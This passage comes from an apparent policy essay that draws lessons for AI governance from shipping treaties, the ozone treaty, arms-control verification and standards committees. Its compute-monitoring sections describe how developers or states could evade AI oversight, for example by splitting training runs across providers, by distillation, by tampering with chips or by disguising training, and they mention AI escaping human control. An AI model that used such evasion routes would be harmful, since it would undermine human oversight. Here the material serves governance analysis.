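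For tankers, the incentive was access to ports. Many port states require every ship that enters to meet international standards, including ships from countries outside the treaty. The National Academies, an American scientific body, observe that shipowners therefore gain no advantage by registering in a country that has not joined. Barrett and his co-authors argue in a Project Syndicate commentary (2024), reprinted in the Taipei Times (2024), that this creates positive feedback, since each country that joins increases the pressure on the rest to do so. They report that ships meeting MARPOL's specifications now carry more than 99 per cent of oil.

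A small example shows how the feedback works. Suppose ten countries receive tankers, access to each country's ports is worth 1 a year to a shipowner, and the equipment costs 3 a year. If two countries turn away tankers without the equipment, an owner who doesn't install it loses 2, which is less than it costs, so the owner goes without. If four countries do so, the owner would lose 4 and therefore installs it. The other six can then require the equipment without driving ships away. Their own shipowners no longer benefit from a government that stays out, because they need the equipment to visit the first four countries.

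The difficult part is getting from none to four, because a country that acts alone loses trade without changing how anyone builds ships. MARPOL dealt with this partly by requiring broad support before it took effect. According to the IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, at least 15 states with half of the world's merchant tonnage had to ratify it. A government could therefore ratify without the risk of being bound almost alone. In an assurance game, a condition like this lets cautious players promise restraint before they trust one another.

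*Tipping Climate Negotiations* (2012) defines a "tipping set" as a group that can lead everyone else to change by changing its own behaviour. In the example, any four countries form a tipping set. A single country with a big enough market could also be one.

The standard that spreads in this way need not be the ideal one. In Barrett's (2022) model, countries decide whether to switch to a cleaner technology, and when enough of them switch, the rest follow. The result can be better than if each country had chosen its own emissions, but it is worse than full cooperation on cutting emissions. Countries accept this second-best standard because they could not sustain full cooperation.

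### Trade in ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, uses trade in a similar way. Its members may not trade in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, with countries that have not joined. Countries outside the treaty can trade CFCs only with each other. As more countries join, that market shrinks, and staying out becomes less attractive.

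The trade ban discourages countries from staying outside and helps members keep their promises. Without it, a factory could move to a country with no limits and ship CFCs back to its old customers. The threat to enforce the ban is also easier to believe because members lose relatively little by enforcing it, since they have agreed to stop using the chemicals anyway.

The treaty has phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2025), a campaign group. Barrett and his co-authors expect the ozone layer to return to its pre-1980 level within a few decades. Members extended the treaty in 2016 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases.

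### Other reasons these treaties worked

Cheap substitutes may explain much of the success against CFCs. Chemical companies developed alternatives for most uses, and the large producers could profit from selling them. In the compliance inequality, substitutes lower *c* and trade restrictions raise *F*. When *c* is low, even a weak penalty may be enough, so we can't conclude from the ozone treaty that trade restrictions would make countries accept a very costly rule.

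High compliance can be misleading, because states may keep a treaty only because it requires little more than they would have done anyway. Victor (2000) made a related point in *Enforcing International Law* about environmental treaties, which typically set commitments first and leave enforcement weak. He argued that the evidence for this approach does not apply to global warming.

The tanker case is less open to this objection, because the rule with higher compliance was also the more expensive one. But Mitchell's comparison explains why shipowners followed the equipment rule once it existed, not why governments agreed to it. Pressure from the United States was a major reason they did. The United States had proposed double hulls, which were even more expensive, and Mitchell says other states accepted segregated tanks largely to avoid them. Szepes likewise attributes the 1973 conference mostly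 to American determination.

A large state can also stop an agreement. In April 2025, countries at the IMO approved a plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions from shipping, which they intended to add to MARPOL. Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero* reports that 63 countries voted for it, 16 voted against and 24 abstained, with strong opposition from the United States. The countries then failed to adopt the plan at the October meeting meant to give final approval. Cleaning Up (2025), a podcast on climate policy, blamed a last-minute American intervention that included tariff threats. The tanker rule went through the same agency and treaty, but with the support of the United States, the most powerful port state.

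Trade penalties are also harder to use when the restricted product matters more. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions in a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy. A country might not carry out a threat that would hurt its own economy, and other countries might see the restrictions as protectionism.

### What an outsider could see in an AI company

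For AI, the tanker case suggests choosing safeguards partly by how easily outsiders can check them. The table compares several possible standards.

| Standard | What an inspector could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Whether an approved assessor tested the model, and what it found | Models that the developer uses only internally |
| Readable reasoning | Samples of the model's written reasoning | Whether the writing reflects how the model reached its answer |
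| Limit on training compute | Chips and their use in declared data centres | Chips in undeclared data centres |
| Minimum spending on safety | Budgets and staff numbers | Whether the research makes the model safer |
| Promise to develop slowly | Release dates and public statements | Progress inside the company |

A limit on training compute is most like the rule requiring ballast tanks, because inspectors can count chips much as arms inspectors count missiles. A promise to develop slowly is more like a limit on oil discharges, because it depends on what a company does each day, which few outsiders can see.

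A rule requiring AI models to be tested before release would be only partly checkable. Buyers and governments can easily tell whether a model has a certificate, but the certificate describes the model only as it was on the day of the test. A developer could later weaken a filter that blocks dangerous requests, just as a shipowner can let a waste separator break. Inspectors would need to check periodically that the model on sale is the one they tested.

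The assessors also need scrutiny. Many flag states leave ship inspections to private certifiers called class societies. Crist reports that competition for customers made some societies less rigorous. The same problem could arise if AI companies can choose and pay their own auditors.

Choosing a costlier rule because it can be checked makes sense only if the rule reduces the danger. Engineers know why a separate ballast tank keeps oil out of the water, but nobody has an equally reliable device for keeping a very capable AI system under control. A government that insisted on a visible safeguard might get high compliance and little safety, and it could lock companies into a method that soon became outdated.

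### Market access as a penalty

In October 2026, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed using market access to enforce AI safety standards. According to the summary in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they want middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union to act together. AI companies could sell in these countries' combined markets only after pre-deployment testing and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities and set up a common system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr think the governments should prepare a joint position for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

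The proposal is structured like MARPOL's port rule. A company could not avoid the condition by moving its headquarters, because the condition would apply where it sells the product. Exclusion would cost the company more with each country that joined.

The threat of losing market access works only if the standard costs a developer less than it earns in the participating countries. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, 30 of it in those countries. It will accept testing that costs 5, but if the standard delays its models so much that it loses 40 a year elsewhere, it will leave. Delay would cost less if every serious rival also had to meet the standard, but a rival that did not need those markets could keep developing at full speed. Market access therefore looks better suited to enforcing tests and audits than a long pause.

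Rules adopted by only some countries are also less effective for software than for ships. A tanker with segregated tanks carries them to every port, so one country's rule can reduce oil pollution near others. An AI company can sell a tested model in one market and a less thoroughly tested one elsewhere, and it might do so whenever separate versions cost less than applying the standard everywhere.

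The participating countries would also have to carry out their threat. A country that turns away one badly equipped tanker can get its oil from another ship. But if all the leading AI developers refused the conditions, the countries would have to do without the best models while competitors abroad used them. The threat is more credible if at least one good developer accepts, because that developer can take over the customers of those that refuse. Like supporters of the shipping plan, the countries might also face retaliation from the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

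Finally, a condition on sales does not apply to models that a developer uses only internally. To cover those, governments would have to make market access depend on audits of the whole company. These audits would be more intrusive than testing a finished product, and companies would have more to lose by agreeing to them.

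## Arms control: what verification cost and what it achieved

A state that lets inspectors in to prove it is keeping an arms control agreement may make itself easier to attack. An inspector who looks for banned missiles in a weapons factory may also learn how to destroy the factory, or how well the permitted missiles work. By contrast, a port inspector who checks an oil tanker for ballast tanks learns little that could hurt its owner.

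In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that states refuse inspections because of what inspectors might learn. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of world output. Two rivals that cut back together could keep the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat secretly. But a state could reassure its rival by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, and Coe and Vaynman consider the cost of inspections negligible next to the cost of an arms race or a war.

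### When an agreement is possible

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and the other watches for signs of it. An agreement has to meet two requirements:

- The watching state must be likely enough to detect a weapons programme that starting one does not pay.
- Inspections must reveal so little else that the watching state does not gain by using the information in a war or an arms race.

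Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret weapons programme costs 1 and has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding before two states next bargain. Success would be worth 50, so the expected gain from trying is 0.2 × 50 − 1 = 9. A state that keeps the agreement receives concessions worth 10. It loses them if the programme succeeds and becomes known, or if the other state detects the programme first. If the chance of detection is *d*, the chance of losing the concessions is 0.2 + 0.8*d*. The expected loss from cheating is therefore 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*d*), which equals or exceeds the expected gain only if *d* is at least 87.5 per cent.

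Suppose a state will sign an arms control agreement only if it can detect at least 87.5 per cent of banned weapons programmes. Satellites would catch only 40 per cent, so it needs inspectors, who would catch 90 per cent. But suppose also that any inspection able to catch more than 80 per cent would show the inspecting state how to win a war. The other state cannot safely accept such an inspection, so they make no agreement, although both would be better off with one.

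In this model, if inspections revealed nothing of military value, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and the inspections would never have to be perfect.

Inspections have to be more intrusive when the restricted weapon is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods. They are more dangerous to the inspected state when inspectors must search places that also hold other secrets.

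### Iraq, battleships and satellites

Coe and Vaynman compare the model with three periods of history. The first is the dispute over Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it planned to resume them once sanctions ended and kept obstructing inspectors. To prove that it had stopped, it would have had to open Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, an agency that hid the weapons programmes but also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusal to open these sites as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

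Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work without inspections. A factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have told whether it was preparing to do so. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have seen how far its military stocks had run down, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

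During the Cold War, talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks later produced the SALT I agreement. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites, which by then made it possible to count missile silos without anyone's permission.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending was caused by fear of inspections. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases themselves and judged the danger of inspections largely from what officials believed at the time. That judgment would be harder to make in advance.

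### Inspectors at the factory gate

Their main example of a successful agreement with inspections is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. Both states had to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These missiles were small and moved around on vehicles, so satellites could not keep track of them.

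The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but later realised that it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology and radar. The final treaty allowed closer inspection of fewer places. American negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations, but considered the chance of detection high enough. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

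One problem was the SS-25, a permitted Soviet missile with a range of 10,500 kilometres. It travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators worried that such a canister could hide an SS-20, which the treaty banned. The SS-25 carried one nuclear warhead and the SS-20 carried three, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors used this difference:

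1. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both types of missile at Soviet bases, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings.
2. At later inspections, a team measured each canister from the outside and compared the result with the earlier readings.
3. If the results differed by more than 50 per cent, the Soviet side had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings, the team could pick one canister at random for the Soviet side to open.

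The detector let inspectors tell how many warheads most of the missiles carried without seeing inside the canister. It made inspections more informative without making them much more dangerous to the Soviet Union.

The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out 60 short-notice inspections in the first three years, the most the INF Treaty allowed. The American inspection agency carried out 452 inspections of several kinds and escorted 270 foreign teams, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Each country could also station up to 30 inspectors at one factory in the other. The Americans lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk, and the Soviets beside a rocket motor plant in Utah. A scanner for railcars leaving Votkinsk arrived late. American opponents of the treaty used the delay to argue that nobody could verify it, according to The Moscow Times (2015). But the Soviet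 Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles in May 1991 (Harahan, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, 2019).

The right to inspect lasted only ten more years. The United States was complaining of Russian violations by 2013 and withdrew from the treaty in 2019, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The dispute arose more than a decade after inspections had ended.

### What checking cost under START

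The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited long-range nuclear weapons. The terms agreed in 1990 allowed each side to deploy up to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying up to 6,000 warheads. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) forecast that START would cost the United States between $410 million and $1.83 billion at first, and then between $100 million and $390 million a year. These sums include destroying weapons as well as inspecting them, but not new satellites. A single imaging satellite may have cost $1.5 billion, though the United States was already using satellites for other intelligence work.

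The office expected START and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe to save at least $9 billion a year once fully in effect. It expected carrying them out to cost at most $490 million a year, or about 5 per cent of the savings. In Gan's example of a pause between two states, by contrast, enough monitoring to deter a breakout at first uses up more than half of what each state gains from cooperating. The two figures are not equivalent, because the office was forecasting what the United States planned to spend, which may not have been enough to deter cheating. Still, the forecast supports Coe and Vaynman's view that money was not the main obstacle.

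Returning to the old limits would be much more expensive. In 2020 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that expanding American forces to START levels would cost the Defense Department between $410 billion and $439 billion (Edwards, *Nuclear Forces Expansion in Response to New START Pact's Expiration*, 2020).

New START, the 2010 successor treaty, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. The two sides extended the treaty by five years in 2021, but Russia later suspended its participation and accused the United States of breaking the rules. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that either state could have legally withdrawn with three months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at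 risk. Russia suspended its participation without using this clause. The treaty expired in February 2026.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has 189 members but no inspection system. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

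The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and no other member had the right to send inspectors. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, eventually admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violations, and Russia accuses the United States, but without inspectors a government that is complying has no accepted way to prove it.

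Biological weapons are difficult to inspect for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give. A small laboratory can make them quickly, and much of the equipment also has medical uses.

| Treaty | How members checked | What checking involved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | Inspections, resident inspectors, neutron detectors and satellites | 452 inspections by the American agency | Both sides destroyed their declared missiles; the United States withdrew in 2019 |
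| START and New START | Inspections, exchanges of data and satellites | For START, a forecast American cost of $100 million to $390 million a year, after higher initial costs | Russia suspended its part in New START, which expired in 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No inspection system | No inspections to pay for | Still in force, despite a large Soviet violation |

The table cannot show how much of the difference was due to inspections, because the treaties covered different weapons. INF and START also had only two main parties, each of which could threaten to rebuild its forces if the other cheated.

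### Slow responses to cheating

Wolfsthal (2020) argues in *Why Arms Control?* that verified agreements helped both superpowers step back from a nuclear confrontation and probably kept the arms race from getting worse. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, is more sceptical, arguing that the US government is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

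The end of the INF Treaty partly supports the sceptics, since the United States withdrew at least six years after its first complaints. A government that slow could not deter a breakout from an AI pause in Gan's main example, where the response window is at most 12 months. The United States could take longer over missiles because it had other nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

### What inspectors can count in AI

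Coe and Vaynman observe that warships are easier to limit without inspections than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and look different from civilian goods. AI development resembles both, since it needs large numbers of specialised chips but also depends on software that fits on a portable drive.

Outsiders can find large data centres by their power use and heat. Chips are harder to find once sold, because they are small and, unlike nuclear material, not radioactive. However, fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, so inspectors could record the chips as they left.

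Better algorithms are much harder to monitor. They let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer chips, so a limit on computing power becomes weaker over time even if everyone obeys it. A developer can also train a large model in secret and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays under the limit, a technique called distillation.

Inspectors may also miss small training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a calculation that a developer could have split the training of BLOOM, an older language model, into 58 parts, each using less than 2 per cent of the total computation. If the developer had rented computers from several companies, no single company would have seen the whole run. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train it, so a limit low enough to catch such work would also cover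 much ordinary research.

A chip count also does not show what a developer intends. The same data centre could train a medical model or a military one, and power readings alone are not even enough to tell AI training from a climate simulation.

### Which checks are ready

Ansari sorted 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI hardware by how soon they could work. The table shows seven of them.

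| Method | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Inspectors visit data centres and chip factories | Usable now | They take many people and are not continuous |
| Power monitoring | Meters reveal long periods of heavy use | Usable now for rough detection | Other large computations look similar |
| Chip registry | Officials track each chip from factory to disposal | Near-term | Smuggled chips are hard to detect |
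| Location checks | Servers time a chip's replies | Near-term | A state might build equipment to fake a location |
| Counters on chips | Each chip records how much computation it does | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Training records | Inspectors repeat parts of a training run | Needs research | Too immature for the largest runs |
| Joint control | A run starts only if several governments approve | Speculative | No prototype |

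Location checks rely on the speed of light. If a chip answers a server within a hundredth of a second, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

To check a training record, an inspector would use copies of the model that the developer saved at intervals during training. The inspector would start from one copy, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether the result matched the next copy. This could show that the developer had trained the model as it claimed, but it would not reveal a second, undeclared model.

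Most of the methods that a treaty among many states would need are still at the research stage. Site inspections are the main exception. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop counters and similar devices, and four more years to deploy them widely. He expects it all to take six to eight years or more. By then, chipmaking may have spread to more countries, leaving no small group of governments able to require the devices in every new chip. Ansari estimates that this opportunity will end in about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or about 2036 on an optimistic one. An agreement signed in 2029, as in Plan A, would therefore have to rely mainly on site inspections, chip records and power readings.

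The devices would also have to withstand tampering by governments. Ansari thinks a well-equipped state could alter individual chips, but not thousands of them one by one. The greater danger is that it would plant a flaw in the design or at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run. No chip is likely to be tamper-proof, so he suggests aiming for chips that show when they have been tampered with, much as nuclear inspectors try to detect interference with what they monitor.

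Ansari made these ratings himself from published research, and governments or chip companies may have made more progress in secret. He rates some methods as usable now even though they work only when everybody cooperates. For example, software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work.

A rival's inspectors could also learn secrets in a data centre, including those of a company's best model or of military work on the same machines. Some chips have a protected area that could confirm a fact about a training run without revealing the model, much as the neutron detector showed the number of warheads but not their design. The versions Ansari reviewed could not yet do this for a run spread over many chips, and the largest runs use hundreds or thousands.

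### How an agreement on AI would end

Finke asks when states should relax an agreed limit on AI development, and how a state could leave the agreement. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the computing power used to train a model. He also assumes that no state can switch off another's chips, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations.

He examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that defined a goal that would end the treaty once met. Most set a time limit or let members withdraw. This may be enough for nuclear missiles, which remain dangerous for as long as they exist. But limiting AI means losing some of its benefits, and states may want to lift the limit once researchers know how to build more capable systems safely.

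Finke judges conditions for relaxing the limit mainly by whether they track the danger. He also considers whether they leave states free to change course, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, and whether they have worked in earlier treaties. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't track the danger. Progress in safety research tracks it better, but experts may disagree about how much is enough. In one trial that Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten cases. When anyone could try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

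He recommends the following terms:

- The agreement lasts for five years, during which members set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit.
- The conditions must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society.
- If members cannot agree on the conditions after five years, they can extend the agreement for two years or end it.
- A member can leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events occur.

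The notice period is based on how long it takes to build a large data centre. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, members would need to restart before that country finished building, and the fastest construction so far took about four months. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could build frontier AI, because states have used such clauses in disputed ways. North Korea, for example, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and many members still do not recognise its withdrawal.

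Four months' notice would give the other members time to prepare only if the departing state waited that long before training larger models. A state planning a secret breakout would give no notice. Finke also warns that if developers expect the agreement to expire, they may spend its last months preparing for a burst of development. Inspectors would then need to watch the construction of new data centres as well as the training of models.

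### Is AI too different from nuclear weapons?

Ansari quotes the researcher Mauricio Baker, who argued in 2023 that, with suitable preparation, AI agreements could be about as easy to verify as nuclear ones. Advanced chips, like the material for nuclear weapons, are expensive to make and come from few places. Inspectors can also count the chips, visit the sites where they are used and keep records of who owns them. Nuclear verification was never perfect either, and the INF Treaty worked even though both sides knew some cheating might go unnoticed.

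Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects the comparison. Ansari reports his view that AI uses ordinary computing spread over many machines, so controlling it would mean controlling nearly all computers, which he considers unrealistic. Small companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on computers on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, and it is unclear whether this method can keep up with them. If it can, Ansari warns, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

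Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, raise a different objection. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as neutron counts, that experts on both sides can check. No comparable measurement can show that an AI system will cause harm before it does. They also point out that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. They suggest that governments may have to begin by exchanging information instead of setting limits.

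Their objection is stronger against Finke's plan for lifting the cap on computing power than against the cap itself. Inspectors can count chips without knowing whether a model is dangerous, but lifting the cap depends on rival states agreeing that more capable AI has become safe. With present methods, states might be able to verify that they had all slowed down but not that it was safe to speed up again.

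## Standards bodies: how committees agree, and how long it takes

A law or treaty can require AI companies to test their models, but somebody still has to decide which tests to use and what counts as a pass. In most industries a standards body does this. It is an organisation in which companies, experts or states write common technical rules. Most standards bodies decide by consensus, which usually requires much more than a simple majority but not always unanimity. A company that dislikes a proposal can therefore delay it for a long time.

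Economists have mainly studied compatibility standards, such as USB and the rules that let any computer connect to the internet. These are largely self-enforcing, but safety standards are not, so the research is a better guide to how long rivals take to agree than to whether they comply afterwards.

### Committees and markets

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways for companies to settle on one standard. In a market, a company can launch a product with its own design and hope that the others follow. In a committee, the companies negotiate and adopt nothing until they agree. Farrell and Saloner found that the committee is slower but more likely to end in a single standard, and that it gives better results overall even when speed is valuable.

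*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes the market contest as a game of "grab the dollar", where the first to move wins but both sides lose if they move at the same time. It describes the committee as a war of attrition, where each side waits for the other to give in.

In an invented example, two companies each have their own design. If both adopt the same one, the company that designed it gets 10 and the other gets 6. If they adopt incompatible designs, each gets 2. They decide in rounds, and each round of delay reduces what they can still gain by a tenth.

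In the market, each company either launches or waits. In one equilibrium, each launches with probability 5/9 in every round. Launching is then worth 5/9 × 2 + 4/9 × 10, or about 5.6, the same as waiting. In the committee, each company either insists on its own design or concedes, and they toss a coin if both concede at once. In the corresponding equilibrium, each has about a 14 per cent chance of conceding in every round.

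| How they decide | Average number of rounds | Chance of a single standard | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 1.2 | 62% | 5.6 |
| Committee | 3.7 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Coin toss at the start | 1 | 100% | 8.0 |

The committee does better than the market because a company in a committee can guarantee itself a payoff of at least 6 by conceding at once. In the market, a company that wants to follow has to wait for its rival to launch, which may take several rounds.

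Farrell and Saloner also studied a mixture of the two, in which companies may launch on their own while they negotiate. This worked better than the committee alone. In the example, a company that launched during the talks would end the deadlock, since its rival would rather follow than be incompatible.

### When the delay is worth it

A coin toss does best in the example because the two designs are equally good, so the companies gain nothing by arguing. Arguing can be useful when one design is better and only its owner knows it, because that company may hold out longer, making the better design more likely to be chosen. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, found that either method can be better, depending on how much there is to gain from choosing the better design.

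In the example, negotiation leaves each company about 1.7 worse off than a coin toss would. Because a coin toss picks the better design half the time, even a committee that always found the better design would justify the wait only if that design was worth roughly 3.4 more to each company than the other, or above. Farrell and Simcoe also found that a neutral outsider with the power to break deadlocks can improve on both methods, even without knowing which design is better.

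These payoffs leave out everyone outside the committee. Farrell and Saloner observed that users have to wait while the members fight. When the standard concerns safety, the public is exposed to the danger while the talks last.

The companies may have little reason to speed things up. If they lost 1 per cent to each round of delay in the example, instead of 10, the committee would take an average of 34 rounds, but each company would still expect about 6.0. A developer that profits from having no safety rule may prefer that the committee never finishes.

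### What slowed the internet's engineers

Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, measured how much commercial rivalry slows a committee, using the public records of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules. Most of the IETF's early members were academics and government researchers. As the internet became a business, the share of participants from private companies rose from about 50 per cent in 1993 to more than 80 per cent in 2001. Microsoft and AOL, for example, sent proposals to the same IETF group on instant messaging while competing for that market.

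Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003, and analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. Drafts that became standards took an average of 774 days from first submission to final revision. The working groups also published informational and experimental documents, which took an average of 595 days. These documents go through the same review but carry no endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them.

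This gave Simcoe a comparison group. A difficult technology or a slow chairman should delay both kinds of document a working group produces, whereas a fight between companies over whose design would win should delay only the standards.

He measured commercial interest with a "suit-to-beard" ratio, a joke about businesspeople and academics. For each draft, this was the share of email addresses on the working group's mailing list that belonged to commercial domains (.com and .net) in the year before the draft arrived. Each extra percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the comparison documents. The commercial share rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of about eight months for a typical standard.

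The estimate depends on the method. When Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, the effect fell to 5.4 days per point. It rose to 12.3 days when he allowed for the possibility that authors had republished contested standards as informational documents. At these rates, a 30-point rise would add five to twelve months. The estimates come from a manuscript, but the journal version, *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), also links the slowdown to commercial conflict.

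In Simcoe's model of a committee, some of this delay leads to a better standard because proposals improve over time. The delay becomes excessive when members would profit from having their own design chosen and cannot fully compensate those whose designs lose.

Simcoe also found that the delay was longest in areas such as internet applications, where the technology was changing fastest, and that it was three to six months longer for standards with academic or non-profit authors. He suggests that these authors had less to offer in a compromise, whereas a large company can give way on one standard in return for support on another. A committee on AI safety could expect long delays because it would have large commercial interests from the start, a fast-changing subject and independent experts with little to trade.

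Farrell and Simcoe list several ways to avoid deadlock, but most suit compatibility standards better than safety standards. A committee can start before companies have invested in rival designs, though it may not yet know which precautions work. It can leave the disputed parts optional, but a company that wants to save money will then choose the weakest option. Members can also take their disagreements to separate bodies, but each developer may then look for the most lenient one. The remaining option is to let somebody outside the dispute decide.

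### Europe's late AI standards

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, relies on a standards committee. The Act regulates high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. It sets out general duties, including risk management and human oversight, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Companies do not have to follow these standards, but under Article 40, regulators must presume that a company that follows an officially listed standard meets the duties the standard covers.

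In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects by 30 April 2025. They gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21, which missed the deadline. The first of the main standards to reach public consultation, a draft on quality management, got there only in October 2025. By then CEN and CENELEC were aiming for the end of 2026. To save time, they also agreed that a small group would finish the most delayed drafts, and that a standard that passed the consultation vote could be published without another vote.

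Legislators then delayed the duties themselves. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and it took effect in July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

| | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards from JTC 21 | 30 April 2025 | End of 2026 (target) | About 20 months |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
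| Duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Legislators postponed the duties, and a main reason was that JTC 21 was late with the standards. JTC 21 had no power to postpone the duties itself. Legislators could have let them apply on time and left companies to prove compliance in other ways. The Act also allows the Commission to write its own specifications when standards are late.

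The Commission also contributed to JTC 21's delay by making its request while the EU was still negotiating the Act, so the experts started work on duties that could still change. Nobody has measured how much commercial conflict slowed JTC 21, as Simcoe did for the IETF, so it is unclear how much of the remaining delay came from that conflict and how much from the difficulty of the subject.

Under the Commission's original proposal, the duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the two new dates. A company that disliked the duties could therefore have gained time by holding up the committee. Fixed dates remove that incentive, and the company may even want the standards sooner because they make compliance easier to prove.

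JTC 21's work covers particular uses of AI, not the race to build more capable models. For developers of general-purpose models, the EU used a code of practice instead. The Commission appointed independent experts in September 2024 to write it, and they published it in July 2025, about ten weeks late. Companies could comment on the drafts and refuse to sign the result, but they could not block it. The experts resemble Farrell and Simcoe's neutral outsider, but one success does not prove that the method is generally faster, and a code is less detailed than a full set of technical standards.

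### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

Some industries have bodies that check companies as well as writing rules for them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident, has done both since 1979. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch operators work, examine equipment and interview managers. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the reports confidential, which encourages staff to admit problems but prevents the public from checking the inspectors' judgment.

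Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' belief that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. The 2011 Fukushima accident showed that this belief was realistic. Japan eventually shut down all its reactors, including those of companies that had nothing to do with the disaster.

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act adds a direct financial cost. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every operator has to contribute, and the maximum is more than $150 million for each reactor it owns. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe over $1.5 billion for another company's accident.

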